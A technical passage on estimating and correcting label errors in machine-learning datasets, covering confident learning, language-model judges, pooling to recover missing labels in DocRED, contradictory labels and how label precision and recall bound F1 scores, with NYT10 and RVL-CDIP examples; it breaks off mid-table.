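In *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020) suspected a similar effect in a collection of news articles with labelled names. Their reviewers read whole articles and found errors in 6.16% of the test set's names. An earlier team, whose annotators read single sentences, had found errors in 5.38% of the sentences. The two figures are only loosely comparable because one counts names and the other counts sentences.

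A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that judges would have decided differently after seeing more. Even so, the result from the RVL-CDIP sample of 16,000 pages was within one point of the result from all 320,000 training pages.

### Confident learning

Software can also estimate the error rate without anyone reading the items. Confident learning, one of the most prominent methods, compares a dataset's labels with a classifier's predictions. The classifier is trained on labels from the same dataset but makes predictions only for items outside its training data, so it cannot repeat labels it has memorized.

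For each class, the method sets a threshold equal to the average probability the classifier gives that class on items carrying its label. An item counts as a confident member of a class if its probability for that class exceeds the threshold. If more than one class qualifies, the item is assigned to the one with the highest probability. The method then builds a table of dataset labels against confident classes, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes. The entries where the two differ are the estimated errors, and the method rescales the table to estimate the error rate for the whole dataset.

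Suppose the threshold for *memo* is 0.80. The classifier gives a page labelled *letter* a probability of 0.93 for *memo* and 0.04 for *letter*, so the method counts the page as a mislabelled memo. This works if the classifier has learned what a memo looks like from mostly correct examples.

The estimates can be close to the true error rate. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested the method on several versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with known label errors. The estimates ranged from 70% to 101% of the true error rate. On a similar set with 100 classes, the estimate was 34.7% and the true rate was 41.3%.

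The method misses systematic errors because the classifier learns them. If an archive files every memo on headed paper as *letter*, a classifier trained on its labels will classify such memos as letters with high confidence. Its predictions match the wrong labels, so the method doesn't flag them. Predicting on separate test pages doesn't help, because the archive labeled those the same way.

Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the 40,000 RVL-CDIP test pages with eleven different classifiers. Their human review had found 11.8% of these labels wrong or unsure. Confident learning estimated error rates of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the classifier, and flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. In the *letter* category, where 30.7% of the test labels were bad, it flagged about one in eight. The most accurate classifier gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest errors. A classifier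 that reproduces a dataset's labels more closely will disagree with the wrong ones less often.

Reiss and colleagues had noticed the same problem and deliberately used weaker models. They compared the dataset's labels with predictions from groups of 16 or 17 models and had people review the labels that differed from most of the predictions. Of the 3,182 flagged labels, 850 (27%) were wrong. The reviewers noticed another 470 errors nearby, for a total of 1,320 among 35,089 labels. That total is a minimum because the team did not draw a random sample of the unflagged labels. Flagging can help people find errors to repair, but it cannot replace a random sample for estimating the error rate.

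### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can instead apply written criteria without first training on the dataset's labels. In November 2026, Guo tested two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark that people have relabelled twice. Guo counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. In a random sample of 292 images, the more recent human relabelling found 32 wrong labels. Both models rejected the labels of 22 images, 15 of which were among the 32, for a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.47. Guo also tested the models on images selected because classifiers kept failing on them. About half of these had wrong labels, and precision rose to 0.86 and recall to 0.68.

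Some of the mismatches may not be the models' mistakes. Guo also scored the older human relabelling against the newer one on the same random images, and its precision was only 0.36 and its recall 0.56. So some of the disagreement must be about what the labels mean.

An auditor who knows how often a judge errs can correct its estimate:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

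On the random ImageNet sample, the models flagged 7.5% of the images, including 47% of those with wrong labels and 2.7% of those with correct ones. The formula gives an error rate of about 11%, which is right because these rates come from the same images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, the models flagged 4.0%, and the formula gives about 3%. But Guo's volunteer found 14 wrong labels among 140 ImageNet-A images, or 10%, and the models had flagged only one of the 14. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new material as on the sample used to measure them.

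Measuring those rates also takes human work. Choi and colleagues applied an equivalent correction to language models that judge other models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Even under favorable assumptions, the correction would have needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit in only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a model it judged.

The estimated error rate can vary considerably with the judge. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), GPT-5.4 flagged 2.6% of a set of questions about images as ambiguous or badly labelled, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 10.5%. Three people found problems with 15.7% of a sample of 127, but the sample deliberately overrepresented questions that a model had flagged, which probably raised their figure.

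Model judges do find real errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit that found 12 defects in a benchmark of scientific programming tasks. People had already reviewed the benchmark, and its makers later confirmed all 12 defects. The paper still recommends expert review of every finding.

A model judge may make the same mistakes as the models being tested. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the official answers to 612 medical questions and flagged 136. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the official answers, upheld 125 of the flags. Claude flagged none of the 60 questions chosen at random from those that all twelve tested models had answered correctly. Those official answers may all be right, or Claude may have made the same errors as the other models. The audit used only models, and the paper releases the flagged questions for clinicians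 to review.

As of late 2026, the evidence supports using model judges to decide which items people should review first. With a model choosing the order, Brunello and colleagues could bring FOLIO to 90% correct labels after people had reviewed fewer than 20% of the items, compared with more than 76% without the model. The error rate should still come from people checking a random sample drawn from all the items, whether or not the model flagged them.

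### Finding labels that are missing

Checking the labels in a dataset does not reveal which labels are missing. Suppose an article states 30 facts and a dataset records ten, nine of them correctly. An audit of the ten recorded labels would find an error rate of 10% but miss the 21 facts missing from the dataset, and adding more reviewers would not change this.

DocRED, a benchmark for extracting facts from Wikipedia articles, had this problem even though people had checked its labels. Each fact is a triple of two named things and the relation between them. Distant supervision from the database Wikidata supplied about 20 candidate triples per article, and a model supplied about eight more. Annotators removed many wrong triples, keeping an average of 12.5 per article, but could not add facts that neither source had supplied. One article names both Max Martin and Shellback as producers of a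 Taylor Swift song, but DocRED recorded only Martin.

Drawing unlabelled items at random would be inefficient. An average article contains about 394 ordered pairs of names, and with 96 possible relations that makes about 38,000 candidate triples. If 22 correct triples are missing from the labels, an annotator who checks 1,000 random candidates can expect to find fewer than one of them.

In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used pooling, in which several models propose candidates and people verify them. They divided 4,053 articles into four parts, trained three different models on three parts at a time and collected the models' confident predictions for the fourth. Two annotators checked each new triple against the article, and a third resolved disagreements. In the first round, the models proposed 11.9 new triples per article, and the annotators accepted 79%. In the second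 round, which covered only the 1,000 articles reserved for evaluation, the models proposed another 14.1 per article, and the annotators accepted 42.6%.

The team also added triples that followed logically from existing ones, such as B being A's sibling where the dataset already had A as B's sibling. The result, Re-DocRED, has 34.9 triples per article in its test set, so nearly two-thirds of the facts now recorded there were missing before. The team assumed the original triples were correct and did not recheck them. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) compared the two versions of 998 articles and counted 22,754 additions but only about 400 removals. Re-DocRED therefore mainly fills in missing labels, and some of the original wrong labels may remain.

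When Tan and colleagues retrained four models on the new labels and tested them on the new test set, F1 rose by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Three of the models had helped propose the new triples, which could have given them an advantage. The fourth, JEREX, had not, but its F1 also rose, from 59.0 to 72.6.

The rise depended on retraining. KD-DocRE, one of the proposing models, scored 64.1 when trained and tested on the old labels. When trained on the old labels and tested on the new ones, it scored 47.6. In that test, 92% of the facts it gave were correct, but it found just 32% of the facts in the new test set, because it had learned from incomplete labels to leave most facts out. After retraining on the new labels, it scored 78.3.

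Pooling finds only facts that at least one model proposes, so annotators never see a kind of fact that all the models miss. The second round added six triples per article that the first had not found, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some facts may still be missing.

Having people read the articles from scratch avoids this dependence on models but is slower and has its own errors. Another team had two experts do this for 96 DocRED articles. Tan and colleagues checked the triples that each method added to those articles and judged 85.8% of the experts' additions correct, compared with 96.3% of their own. In one article about a school, the experts mistook the years when former pupils attended for their dates of birth and death. Tan and colleagues were grading their own work, and the comparison doesn't measure how many facts each method missed. They estimated that annotating an article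 from scratch takes about 40 minutes, while two rounds of checking proposals take 15 minutes.

Annotators can estimate how complete a pooled dataset is by labeling a small random sample of its articles from scratch. If they find 100 correct facts and the pooled labels include 85 of them, the dataset contains roughly 85% of the facts. The true share will be lower if people and models tend to overlook the same facts.

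## Finding texts that contradict each other

Auditors who judge items one at a time can miss contradictory examples, which are identical or equivalent texts that carry different labels in the same dataset. If one bank check is filed under *budget* and a similar one under *invoice*, a judge who sees either check alone may accept its label. The conflict appears only when someone compares the two pages.

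Contradictory labels, unlike isolated errors, follow no rule that a system can learn from the text. If an archive files similar checks sometimes under *budget* and sometimes under *invoice*, and nothing on the check indicates which, more training data won't help. If it files 999 memos under *memo* and one under *letter*, a system can still learn the rule, and a correct system loses one point on the stray page. If it files every memo on headed paper under *letter*, the labels are wrong but consistent, so a system can learn them too.

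*R+R* (2025), which examines datasets of software vulnerabilities, gives two possible reasons for conflicting labels on the same item. Either the classes overlap, so that more than one label fits, or at most one of the labels is right. Correcting labels fixes only the second problem.

### Identical texts

The search that needs the least computation uses a hash, a short code computed from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never share one. *Scientific statement classification dataset from arXMLiv 08.2018* (Ginev, 2019) describes a dataset with one folder per label, where each file's name is the hash of its contents. A paragraph with two labels therefore appears as the same filename in two folders, and a short script could count every such case. Ginev and Miller do not report a count.

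The layout hides how often each text occurred. A folder cannot hold two files with the same name, so a sentence that 900 authors called a theorem and one author called a lemma leaves one file in each folder and looks evenly split. An auditor with access to the original papers should count the copies before removing any.

Other datasets contain identical items with different labels, for various reasons. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that 831 ImageNet training images are exact copies of images used for scoring, and that all 831 have different labels from their copies. This could happen if the makers removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* (2021) reports identical documents with different labels in several widely reused text collections. One of them, Ohsumed, originally allowed several labels per document, and an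 earlier team had made a separate copy for each label. Every label on those copies may be right, but a system that gives one answer per text can't match them all.

*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found 19 programs in the malware dataset MaleX that are listed both as malware and as benign, so at least one label for each program must be wrong.

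Reading some of the conflicting groups can reveal how the conflicts arose. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) examined 30 groups of duplicated code with inconsistent labels and found that the causes depended on how each dataset was collected. The D2A dataset took its labels from tools that scan code for bugs. The same function could receive the same warning in several versions of a project. If a programmer edited the flagged lines in one version but not in the others, the function ended up with conflicting labels.

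### Texts that differ only in details

Two paragraphs can be equivalent for the task without being identical. "Let f be a continuous function on X" and "Let g be a continuous function on Y" have different hashes, but changing the letters is no reason to label them differently.

The arXiv dataset contains many paragraphs like these. Ginev also released a version with all formulas removed, which has 418,682 fewer paragraphs because some became identical to others in their class. The *lemma* class shrank by 12.0% and *theorem* by 5.9%, while *abstract* lost less than 0.01%. Together, *lemma*, *theorem* and *proposition* account for 72% of the loss. These figures only count repetition within each class, but comparing filenames between folders in this version would also find paragraphs with the same wording but different labels. Some matches would be false, since two statements with the same words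 and different formulas may have little in common. Replacing only the variable names with a placeholder would be more cautious.

Looser matches need a two-stage search, because comparing every pair of items in detail would take too long. Larson and Leach used one to look for copies of test pages in the RVL-CDIP training set. Their software first summarized each page's appearance as a list of numbers and picked the ten most similar training pages for each test page. It then compared the recognized text and visual details of those pairs more closely. On 1,472 pairs that the team had judged by hand, the method found 82.9% of the true matches and made no false ones. An auditor looking for contradictions would run the same kind of search and keep the pairs whose labels differ. For the arXiv paragraphs, comparing the text would be enough.

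People still have to read these pairs, because a small difference in wording can change the correct label. "We prove that every such graph is planar" and "We conjecture that every such graph is planar" differ by one word but should get different labels. Two texts are equivalent if they would get the same label under the written criteria.

### Document types filed under two labels

Checks from two different banks may share little text and look different, so a search for near-copies can miss them. Human judges can find such cases by noting which document types recur during an audit and counting how many of each type appear in each class. Larson and Leach found the conflicting labels on checks and press releases this way.

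Sometimes the list of classes alone reveals the problem. Five malware families in MaleX each appear as two classes whose names differ only in a suffix, such as `Win32:Allaple` and `Win32:Allaple [Wrm]`.

### The limit that contradictions set

Contradictions limit the score of any system that reads only the text. Such a system has no basis for treating equivalent texts differently, so the best it can do is give every text in a group that group's most common label. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore:

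best accuracy = sum of each group's largest label count / number of texts

A text with no equivalents forms a group of one and adds 1 to the sum. Suppose a test set has 100 paragraphs, ten of which belong to two groups:

| Texts | Labels | Most that one answer per group can match |
|---|---|---|
| 90 unique paragraphs | One each | 90 |
| 6 copies of one statement | 4 *theorem*, 2 *lemma* | 4 |
| 4 copies of another | 2 *theorem*, 1 *lemma*, 1 *corollary* | 2 |
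| Total: 100 | | 96 |

No system that reads only the paragraphs can be guaranteed an accuracy above 0.96. The same limit applies to micro F1 when every paragraph has one label.

The bank checks can be treated as one large group. Larson and Leach found checks on 8.8% of the *budget* pages they reviewed and 3.8% of the *invoice* pages. Each category has 25,000 pages, so if those shares hold throughout, there are 2,200 checks under *budget* and 950 under *invoice*. The best fixed rule, answering *budget* for every check, matches 2,200 of the 3,150 labels, or about 70%. The percentages correspond to only 126 checks in samples of 1,000 pages per category, so the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 78%. The 950 mismatches would lower accuracy by 1.9 points on the two categories together, but by only 0.24 points on the whole dataset.

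A real system's accuracy on such a group can equal the limit. The RVL-CDIP test set contains 54 copies of a page reading "image not available online", 43 of them labelled *advertisement*. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels answered *advertisement* for all 54, so each matched 43 labels, or 80%. No category fits the page, so none of those matches is a correct answer.

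The formula gives an upper limit for two reasons. It uses each group's most common label in the test set, while a trained system has to rely on its training data, where another label may be more common. It also counts only the contradictions the auditor found, and any others would lower the limit.

A system can exceed the limit if it uses information that the auditor ignored when grouping the items. Most RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code stamped on them for the lawsuits, and the codes correlate with the archive's categories. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages whose correct category was missing, ambiguous or unsettled, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others. A model might use the same codes to predict where the archive filed a check, and so score above 70% without being better at recognizing invoices.

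The same reasoning applies when classes overlap without sharing exact copies. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022) derives the best possible accuracy for such data and tests it on artificial classes that overlap by a known amount. Two different types of classifier matched the predicted limit. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) estimates that contradictory annotations in LVIS, a dataset for locating objects in photographs, limit the score to between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100. The best models were already at the upper end of that range. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst conclude that current models are powerful enough for the task, but a more cautious conclusion is that LVIS can no longer show whether a new model is better.

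### One statement, three names

In the arXiv statements, the most likely source of contradictions is the choice between *theorem*, *lemma* and *proposition*. All three are worded in the same way, and authors choose between them largely by the result's role in the paper, which isn't part of the model's input.

Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written for the proof checker Lean, gives some evidence about how people choose between "theorem" and "lemma". Lean treats the commands `theorem` and `lemma` identically, so the choice matters only to human readers. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) compares 129,444 theorems with 46,123 lemmas. On average, other results in the library cite a theorem 5.16 times and a lemma 3.52 times, but 37% of the theorems have no citations. The choice of word therefore loosely reflects a result's role, but the citations that show this role are not part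 of the result's statement.

The statement is still somewhat informative, however. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tried to predict which theorems Mathlib's contributors list as the main results of a file. Proofs were more useful than statements for this, but a language model that saw only the statements still ranked a main result above another theorem in 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is only indirect evidence about the arXiv labels, because being a main result is not quite the same as being called a theorem, and Mathlib's formal statements differ from arXiv prose.

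### From 50 classes to 13

Ginev and Miller dealt with the overlap by merging the groups of labels that their model mixed up, which they called "confusion nests", and dropping 25 other labels. The largest merge put nine labels, including *theorem*, *lemma*, *corollary* and *conjecture*, into *proposition*.

The change raised the best model's F1 from 0.67 to 0.91, but it also made the task easier to guess, because merging makes the most common class larger. A correction for guessing measures how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score the model covered:

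corrected score = (score − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

| | 50 classes | 13 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Most common class | *proof* | *proposition* |
| Score for always answering it | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Best model's score | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Corrected score | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The gain is 0.24 before the correction and 0.27 after it, so easier guessing does not explain the rise. This calculation assumes that both scores are micro F1. The 50-class guessing score supports this, since *proof* makes up 20% of the original dataset. The correction also assumes that a model that can't identify the class picks the most common one. If it guessed each class as often as that class occurs, the corrected scores would be 0.63 and 0.88, and the gain would be about the same.

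The correction cannot show whether the merges were justified. Merging two labels counts every confusion between them as a match, whether or not a better reader could have told them apart. Choosing merges based on a model's confusions is therefore almost certain to raise that model's score.

The best argument for the merge is that a paragraph's text may not show which of the merged labels its author chose. *Lemma* is the most common of the nine labels merged into *proposition*, with 1,320,646 of 4,060,029 paragraphs. If the text gave no clue to which of the nine the author had chosen, a system could do no better than to answer *lemma* every time, and it would get 2.7 million paragraphs wrong. No system could then score above 0.74 on the 50 classes, and the model's 0.67 would be close to that limit.

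A rough calculation from Ginev and Miller's results suggests that the model learned little about how authors choose between the nine labels. The dropped labels cover only 1% of the paragraphs, so removing them explains about one point of the 24-point rise. If the model's other mistakes stayed the same, confusions between merged labels explain the rest, and presumably nearly all of those were within *proposition*. The 13-class model recognized 98% of *proposition* paragraphs. If the 50-class model also placed 98% of them in that group, it chose the right label for roughly 40% of them, compared with 33% for always answering *lemma*.

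Mishra and colleagues also included every theorem-like statement in their *theorem* class, but they did so to build a searchable collection of mathematical results, not because of a model's mistakes.

One argument against the merge is that a model's confusions show only what that model failed to learn. The practice is not unusual. *Knowledge Guided Disambiguation for Large-Scale Scene Classification with Multi-Resolution CNNs* (2016) describes merging categories of photographs in the same way to make training easier. In a benchmark, though, the merged classes also determine what later models can get credit for, so a model that can tell a conjecture from a proved theorem gets no credit for it on the 13-class task. Ginev and Miller also trained with a weighted loss, which counts errors on some classes more than others. This can lower overall accuracy, so the 40% may understate how much can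 be learned from the text.

The dropped labels raise a similar concern. Ginev and Miller dropped *method*, which had 50,968 paragraphs, but kept *keywords*, which had only 1,565, so rarity can't explain the choice. Many readers would also expect a classification of scientific statements to include *method*.

Some merges also depend on how little of the paper the model sees. Ginev and Miller merged *discussion* with *conclusion*, although they note that a conclusion always comes at the end of an article, which would help to distinguish the two. They suggest that models with access to the whole document might handle the original classes. Such models could use position to distinguish identical paragraphs, so the limit calculated from the paragraphs alone would not apply to them.

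A stronger model trained on the original 50 labels would test the case for merging. If it scored well above 0.74 using only the paragraphs, the text must distinguish some of the nine labels. Scoring the old model's 50-class answers against the 13 merged labels would show how much of the rise came from counting former mistakes as matches. A result near 0.91 would mean that almost all of it did, while a much lower result would mean that training on the new classes also helped.

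## Working out what the errors do to F1

A thorough audit of harvested labels measures label precision, the share of recorded labels that are right, and label recall, the share of right labels that the dataset contains. Together they determine the label ceiling, the F1 of a perfect system, because such a system disagrees with the dataset exactly where the dataset is wrong. The effect on an imperfect system's score depends on whether its mistakes match the label errors, so the same label errors can lower one system's score and raise another's.

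### The score of a perfect system

Suppose again that an article states 30 facts and a dataset records ten, nine of them correctly. Label precision is 9/10 and label recall is 9/30. A perfect system gives all 30 facts, and nine of them match a recorded label, so its measured precision is 9/30, the same as label recall. It finds nine of the ten recorded labels, so its measured recall is 9/10, the same as label precision.

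The same happens in any dataset. Let t be the number of true facts, r the number of recorded facts, and m the number that are both true and recorded:

| | Labels scored against the truth | Perfect system scored against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | m / r | m / t |
| Recall | m / t | m / r |

Swapping precision and recall does not change F1, so the perfect system's F1 is the F1 of the labels themselves:

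label ceiling = 2 × label precision × label recall / (label precision + label recall) = 2m / (t + r)

For the article, this is 18/40, or 0.45.

Missing labels lower a perfect system's measured precision, while wrong labels lower its recall. If a dataset lacks 30% of the true labels and contains no wrong ones, a perfect system has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1. If 30% of the recorded labels are wrong and none are missing, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.70. F1 is 0.82 in both cases. Low precision with high recall may therefore point to missing labels, but a system that predicts too many labels produces the same pattern.

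When every item has exactly one label, a wrong label affects two classes, because the item is also missing from its correct class. Larson and Leach found that 31.3% of the 25,000 tobacco pages filed under *letter* were errors, which limits a perfect system's measured recall for *letter* to about 0.69. Of these errors, 3,253 were memos. A perfect system labels them *memo*, and they count as false positives, which limits its measured precision for *memo* to at most 0.88. Only 6% of the pages filed under *memo* were errors, so an auditor who checked only that category would not expect precision to be this low.

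Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, provide enough data to calculate ceilings for seven versions of one dataset. They took about 217,000 words of Estonian text in which experts had marked the names of people, places and organizations. They then labelled the same words automatically from lists of names in Wikidata, putting more manual work into the matching rules for each successive version. Four of the versions show the range:

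| Version | Label precision | Label recall | Label ceiling (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

A perfect name recognizer would score 0.28 against the first version and 0.54 against the last. More work on the rules did not always help. Between versions 2 and 3, recall rose by four points but precision halved.

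### NYT10 under two sets of labels

NYT10, a benchmark that matches *New York Times* sentences with Freebase, shows how much the ceiling matters for real systems. For *Manual Evaluation Matters*, annotators relabelled 9,744 test sentences, 5,000 of which had no Freebase relation. Four annotators read each sentence and could choose one or more of 25 relations, without seeing the Freebase label or any model's answer. A relation counted if more than half of them chose it, and the researchers settled the remaining conflicts.

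The annotators found 3,899 facts. Measured against these, the Freebase labels had a precision of 69.1% and a recall of 33.9%, which puts the label ceiling at 0.455. That is about 1,320 correct labels, 590 wrong ones and 2,580 missing ones. The ceiling would be 0.82 if the wrong labels were the only errors and 0.51 if the missing labels were, so most of the loss comes from facts that Freebase lacks.

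The researchers scored a range of models against both sets of labels. The models read all the sentences that name a pair and predict the relations between the two names. The scores for four of them, in micro F1, are:

| Model | Freebase labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BGWA | 0.374 | 0.540 |
| PCNN with attention | 0.391 | 0.565 |
| RESIDE | 0.405 | 0.433 |
| BERT | 0.512 | 0.624 |

BERT, a language model trained on a large body of text before it learns the task, scored 0.512 on the Freebase labels, above the ceiling. This is possible because the ceiling is the score of a system that gives every true fact, not the highest possible score. A system that gave only the 1,320 facts that are both true and in Freebase would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.69, for an F1 of 0.82. BERT could therefore beat a perfect system by leaving out facts that Freebase tends to lack, by copying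 wrong labels, or both. The scoring method made it easier to benefit from leaving facts out, since the researchers used whichever confidence cut-off gave each model its highest F1.

The rise from 0.512 to 0.624 reflects different test sentences as well as better labels. The Freebase test uses about 158,000 sentences, 96% of which have no relation label. Only 32% of the 9,744 sentences in the human test have none, so a model has fewer chances to produce false positives. The sentences that annotators did not read probably contain more missing facts, so the ceiling for the full Freebase test is likely to be below 0.455. A BERT model also selected which unlabelled sentences the annotators read, and it is unclear whether this raised or lowered BERT's own score.

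The researchers also reduced the original 53 relations to 25, so neither column is comparable with earlier published results on NYT10. This lowered the F1 of PCNN with attention, a convolutional network, from 0.402 to 0.391, even though merging classes usually makes a task easier. The original list had 12 separate relations for regional capitals, including one for US state capitals. The researchers suspect that models had learned to answer with that relation whenever the first name was a US state, whatever the sentence stated.

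The order of the models changed as well. RESIDE led BGWA by 3 points on the Freebase labels and trailed it by almost 11 on the human ones. Both models also use the types of the two names, such as person or place. The researchers suspect that the models therefore learned which types of names Freebase links instead of what the sentences express. That would explain RESIDE's small gain, but not why BGWA gained nearly as much as PCNN. When the researchers scored single sentences instead of pairs of names, BGWA's lead over RESIDE shrank to 1 point.

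A change in the test sentences could have caused some of this reordering, so the researchers also scored two models on the same items with both sets of labels. Among the most confident answers, changing only the labels reversed the models' order, with a BERT model clearly ahead of PCNN with attention on the Freebase labels and clearly behind it on the human ones.

### The same newspaper with the opposite result

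An earlier re-evaluation of the same data, *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), asked annotators only whether each sentence expressed the relation that Freebase had assigned to it. They said yes for 5,202 of 9,955 sentences (52%). Macro F1 for four models that classify single sentences fell from 0.547–0.610 on the Freebase labels to 0.390–0.459 on the human labels.

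Nearly all of the loss in F1 came from precision, which fell from 0.72 to between 0.42 and 0.45, while recall stayed the same or rose by up to 5 points. When an annotator rejects a label, a model answer that matched it changes from a true positive to a false positive. Averaged over the relations, more than a quarter of the models' answers had matched labels that the annotators rejected, so copying label errors had raised the models' scores considerably.

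The two re-evaluations differ because their annotators could find different errors. Zhu and colleagues' test set contained only sentences with a Freebase relation, and annotators were asked only whether each sentence expressed that relation, so the audit removed wrong labels but added no missing ones. They considered their test set free of both kinds of error, but *Manual Evaluation Matters* objects that many of the rejected sentences express some other relation. A fall in F1 after this kind of audit shows that wrong labels had helped the models, but not that the original scores were too high overall.

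Here too, the best of the four models on the Freebase labels came second on the human labels. Among models that classify pairs of names, the one that led on the Freebase labels, 0.453 to 0.443, trailed on the human labels, 0.395 to 0.418.

### Hiding labels on purpose

The effect of missing labels is hard to separate from everything else that changes when a real dataset is re-evaluated. Tan and colleagues therefore created missing labels in Re-TACRED, a dataset whose labels other researchers had already corrected. Each of its 91,467 sentences has two marked names, and a model must choose one of 39 relations or *no relation*. The team replaced 30% of the relation labels with *no relation* in the training, development and test data, then trained the same kind of model on both versions. F1 fell from 90.9 to 68.5 on a 100-point scale.

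Some of that fall came from the scoring and some from the model having learned from incomplete labels. The ceiling derivation helps to separate them, assuming that the team hid labels at random. Hiding 30% of the test labels removes 30% of a model's matches, so its precision falls by that proportion while its recall stays the same:

| Training labels | Test labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
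| Complete | Complete | 90.6 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Complete | 30% hidden | 63.4 (calculated) | 91.3 (calculated) | 74.8 (calculated) |
| 30% hidden | 30% hidden | 65.6 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% hidden | Complete | 93.7 (calculated) | 71.7 (calculated) | 81.3 (calculated) |

By this estimate, incomplete test labels alone would lower the original model's F1 by 16 points. Training on incomplete labels lowers F1 by another 6, mostly because the new model leaves out more facts. Scored against the complete labels, the new model would get about 81, which is about 10 points below the original, although the measured gap is 22.

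The team also ran an easier task in which every pair has a relation and the model only has to identify which one. F1 fell only from 96.8 to 96.5. This task leaves out the pairs whose labels were hidden, so the model has less training data but no false examples of *no relation*. The confusion was almost entirely about whether a relation exists rather than which one it is.

Tan and colleagues use the gap between the two tasks as a warning sign. The gap was 6 points on Re-TACRED, 19 on the uncorrected TACRED and 28 with the hidden labels. It was also 28 on DocRED before the additions that produced Re-DocRED. The gap on DocRED fits the many missing labels that annotators later found there, but a wide gap is weak evidence by itself, because finding the few related pairs among nearly 400 in an article may be harder than naming their relations.

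### Random errors and copied errors

For datasets with one label per item, such as the arXiv statements, micro F1 equals accuracy and the effect of label errors is easier to write down. The simplest assumption is what Hedderich and colleagues call uniform noise, in which each label has the same probability e of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With k classes, a system whose own mistakes are unrelated to the label errors gets:

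measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e / (k − 1)

Here a is the system's true accuracy. The first term covers right answers to correctly labelled items. The second covers wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label, which is rare when there are many classes. With 13 classes and 5% label errors, a system with a true accuracy of 0.95 would score 0.90, and the second term would contribute only 0.0002.

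The formula can also be solved for the true accuracy. If the arXiv statement labels had no errors, Ginev and Miller's score of 0.91 would be the model's true accuracy. With 5% uniform errors, the true accuracy would be 0.96, and with 9% it would be 1. Above 9%, the formula has no solution, because a system unaffected by the errors could not score as high as 0.91.

However, errors in harvested labels are rarely uniform. Hedderich and colleagues also examined Clothing1M, a set of shopping photographs labelled from the surrounding text. Only 38% of those labels are right, and the errors tend to be mix-ups between similar garments, such as jackets labelled as hoodies or down coats. A model that tends to confuse jackets with hoodies will match more of these labels than the formula predicts, and so will a model that has learned the errors from its training data.

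A more general calculation needs no assumption about the pattern of errors. It divides the items into those with right labels and those with wrong ones:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × s + e × x

true accuracy = (1 − e) × s + e × b

In these formulas, s is the share of correctly labelled items that the system gets right. On the mislabelled items, x is the share for which it copies the wrong label, and b is the share for which it gives the right answer. Subtracting one line from the other gives:

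measured accuracy − true accuracy = e × (x − b)

Label errors therefore raise a system's score if it copies wrong labels more often than it corrects them, and lower the score if it corrects them more often. This change in score can never exceed the error rate.

Suppose 10% of the arXiv test labels were wrong, which is close to the rate for the tobacco pages. The measured 0.91 would be consistent with all of these cases:

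| Wrong labels copied | Mislabelled items answered correctly | Correctly labelled items answered correctly | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 50% | 96% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.81 |

The correctly labelled items could contribute at most 0.90, so the model would have to match at least a tenth of the wrong labels. Counting errors narrows the range of possible accuracies, but the model's answers on the mislabelled items determine where in that range its accuracy falls.

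A similar split works for F1 when an item can have several labels. Let n be the number of answers a system gives. Of these, g match right labels, w match wrong labels, and h are right but missing from the dataset. With t true facts and r recorded ones, as before:

measured F1 = 2 × (g + w) / (n + r)

true F1 = 2 × (g + h) / (n + t)

In the article with 30 facts, one of the ten recorded labels is wrong. If a system gives ten answers, of which seven match correct labels, one matches the wrong label, and two are correct but unrecorded, its measured F1 is 16/20, or 0.80. Its true F1 is 18/40, or 0.45. The system misses 21 of the 30 facts but scores far above a perfect system, whose measured F1 on the same labels would be 0.45.

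### When the negatives are only unlabelled

Some harvested datasets, such as the Reddit comments with sarcasm tags, label only one class. Researchers call learning from such data positive-unlabelled learning, and they usually score it by treating every unmarked item as a negative.

The true scores can be recovered if two rates are known. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the correction for recall and precision, and Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, extend it to F1 and other measures. The sarcasm corpus can serve as an example, with rates from Khodak and colleagues' checks and an invented detector:

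| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments with a tag | c | 0.25% |
| Share of tagged comments that are sarcastic | β | 99% |
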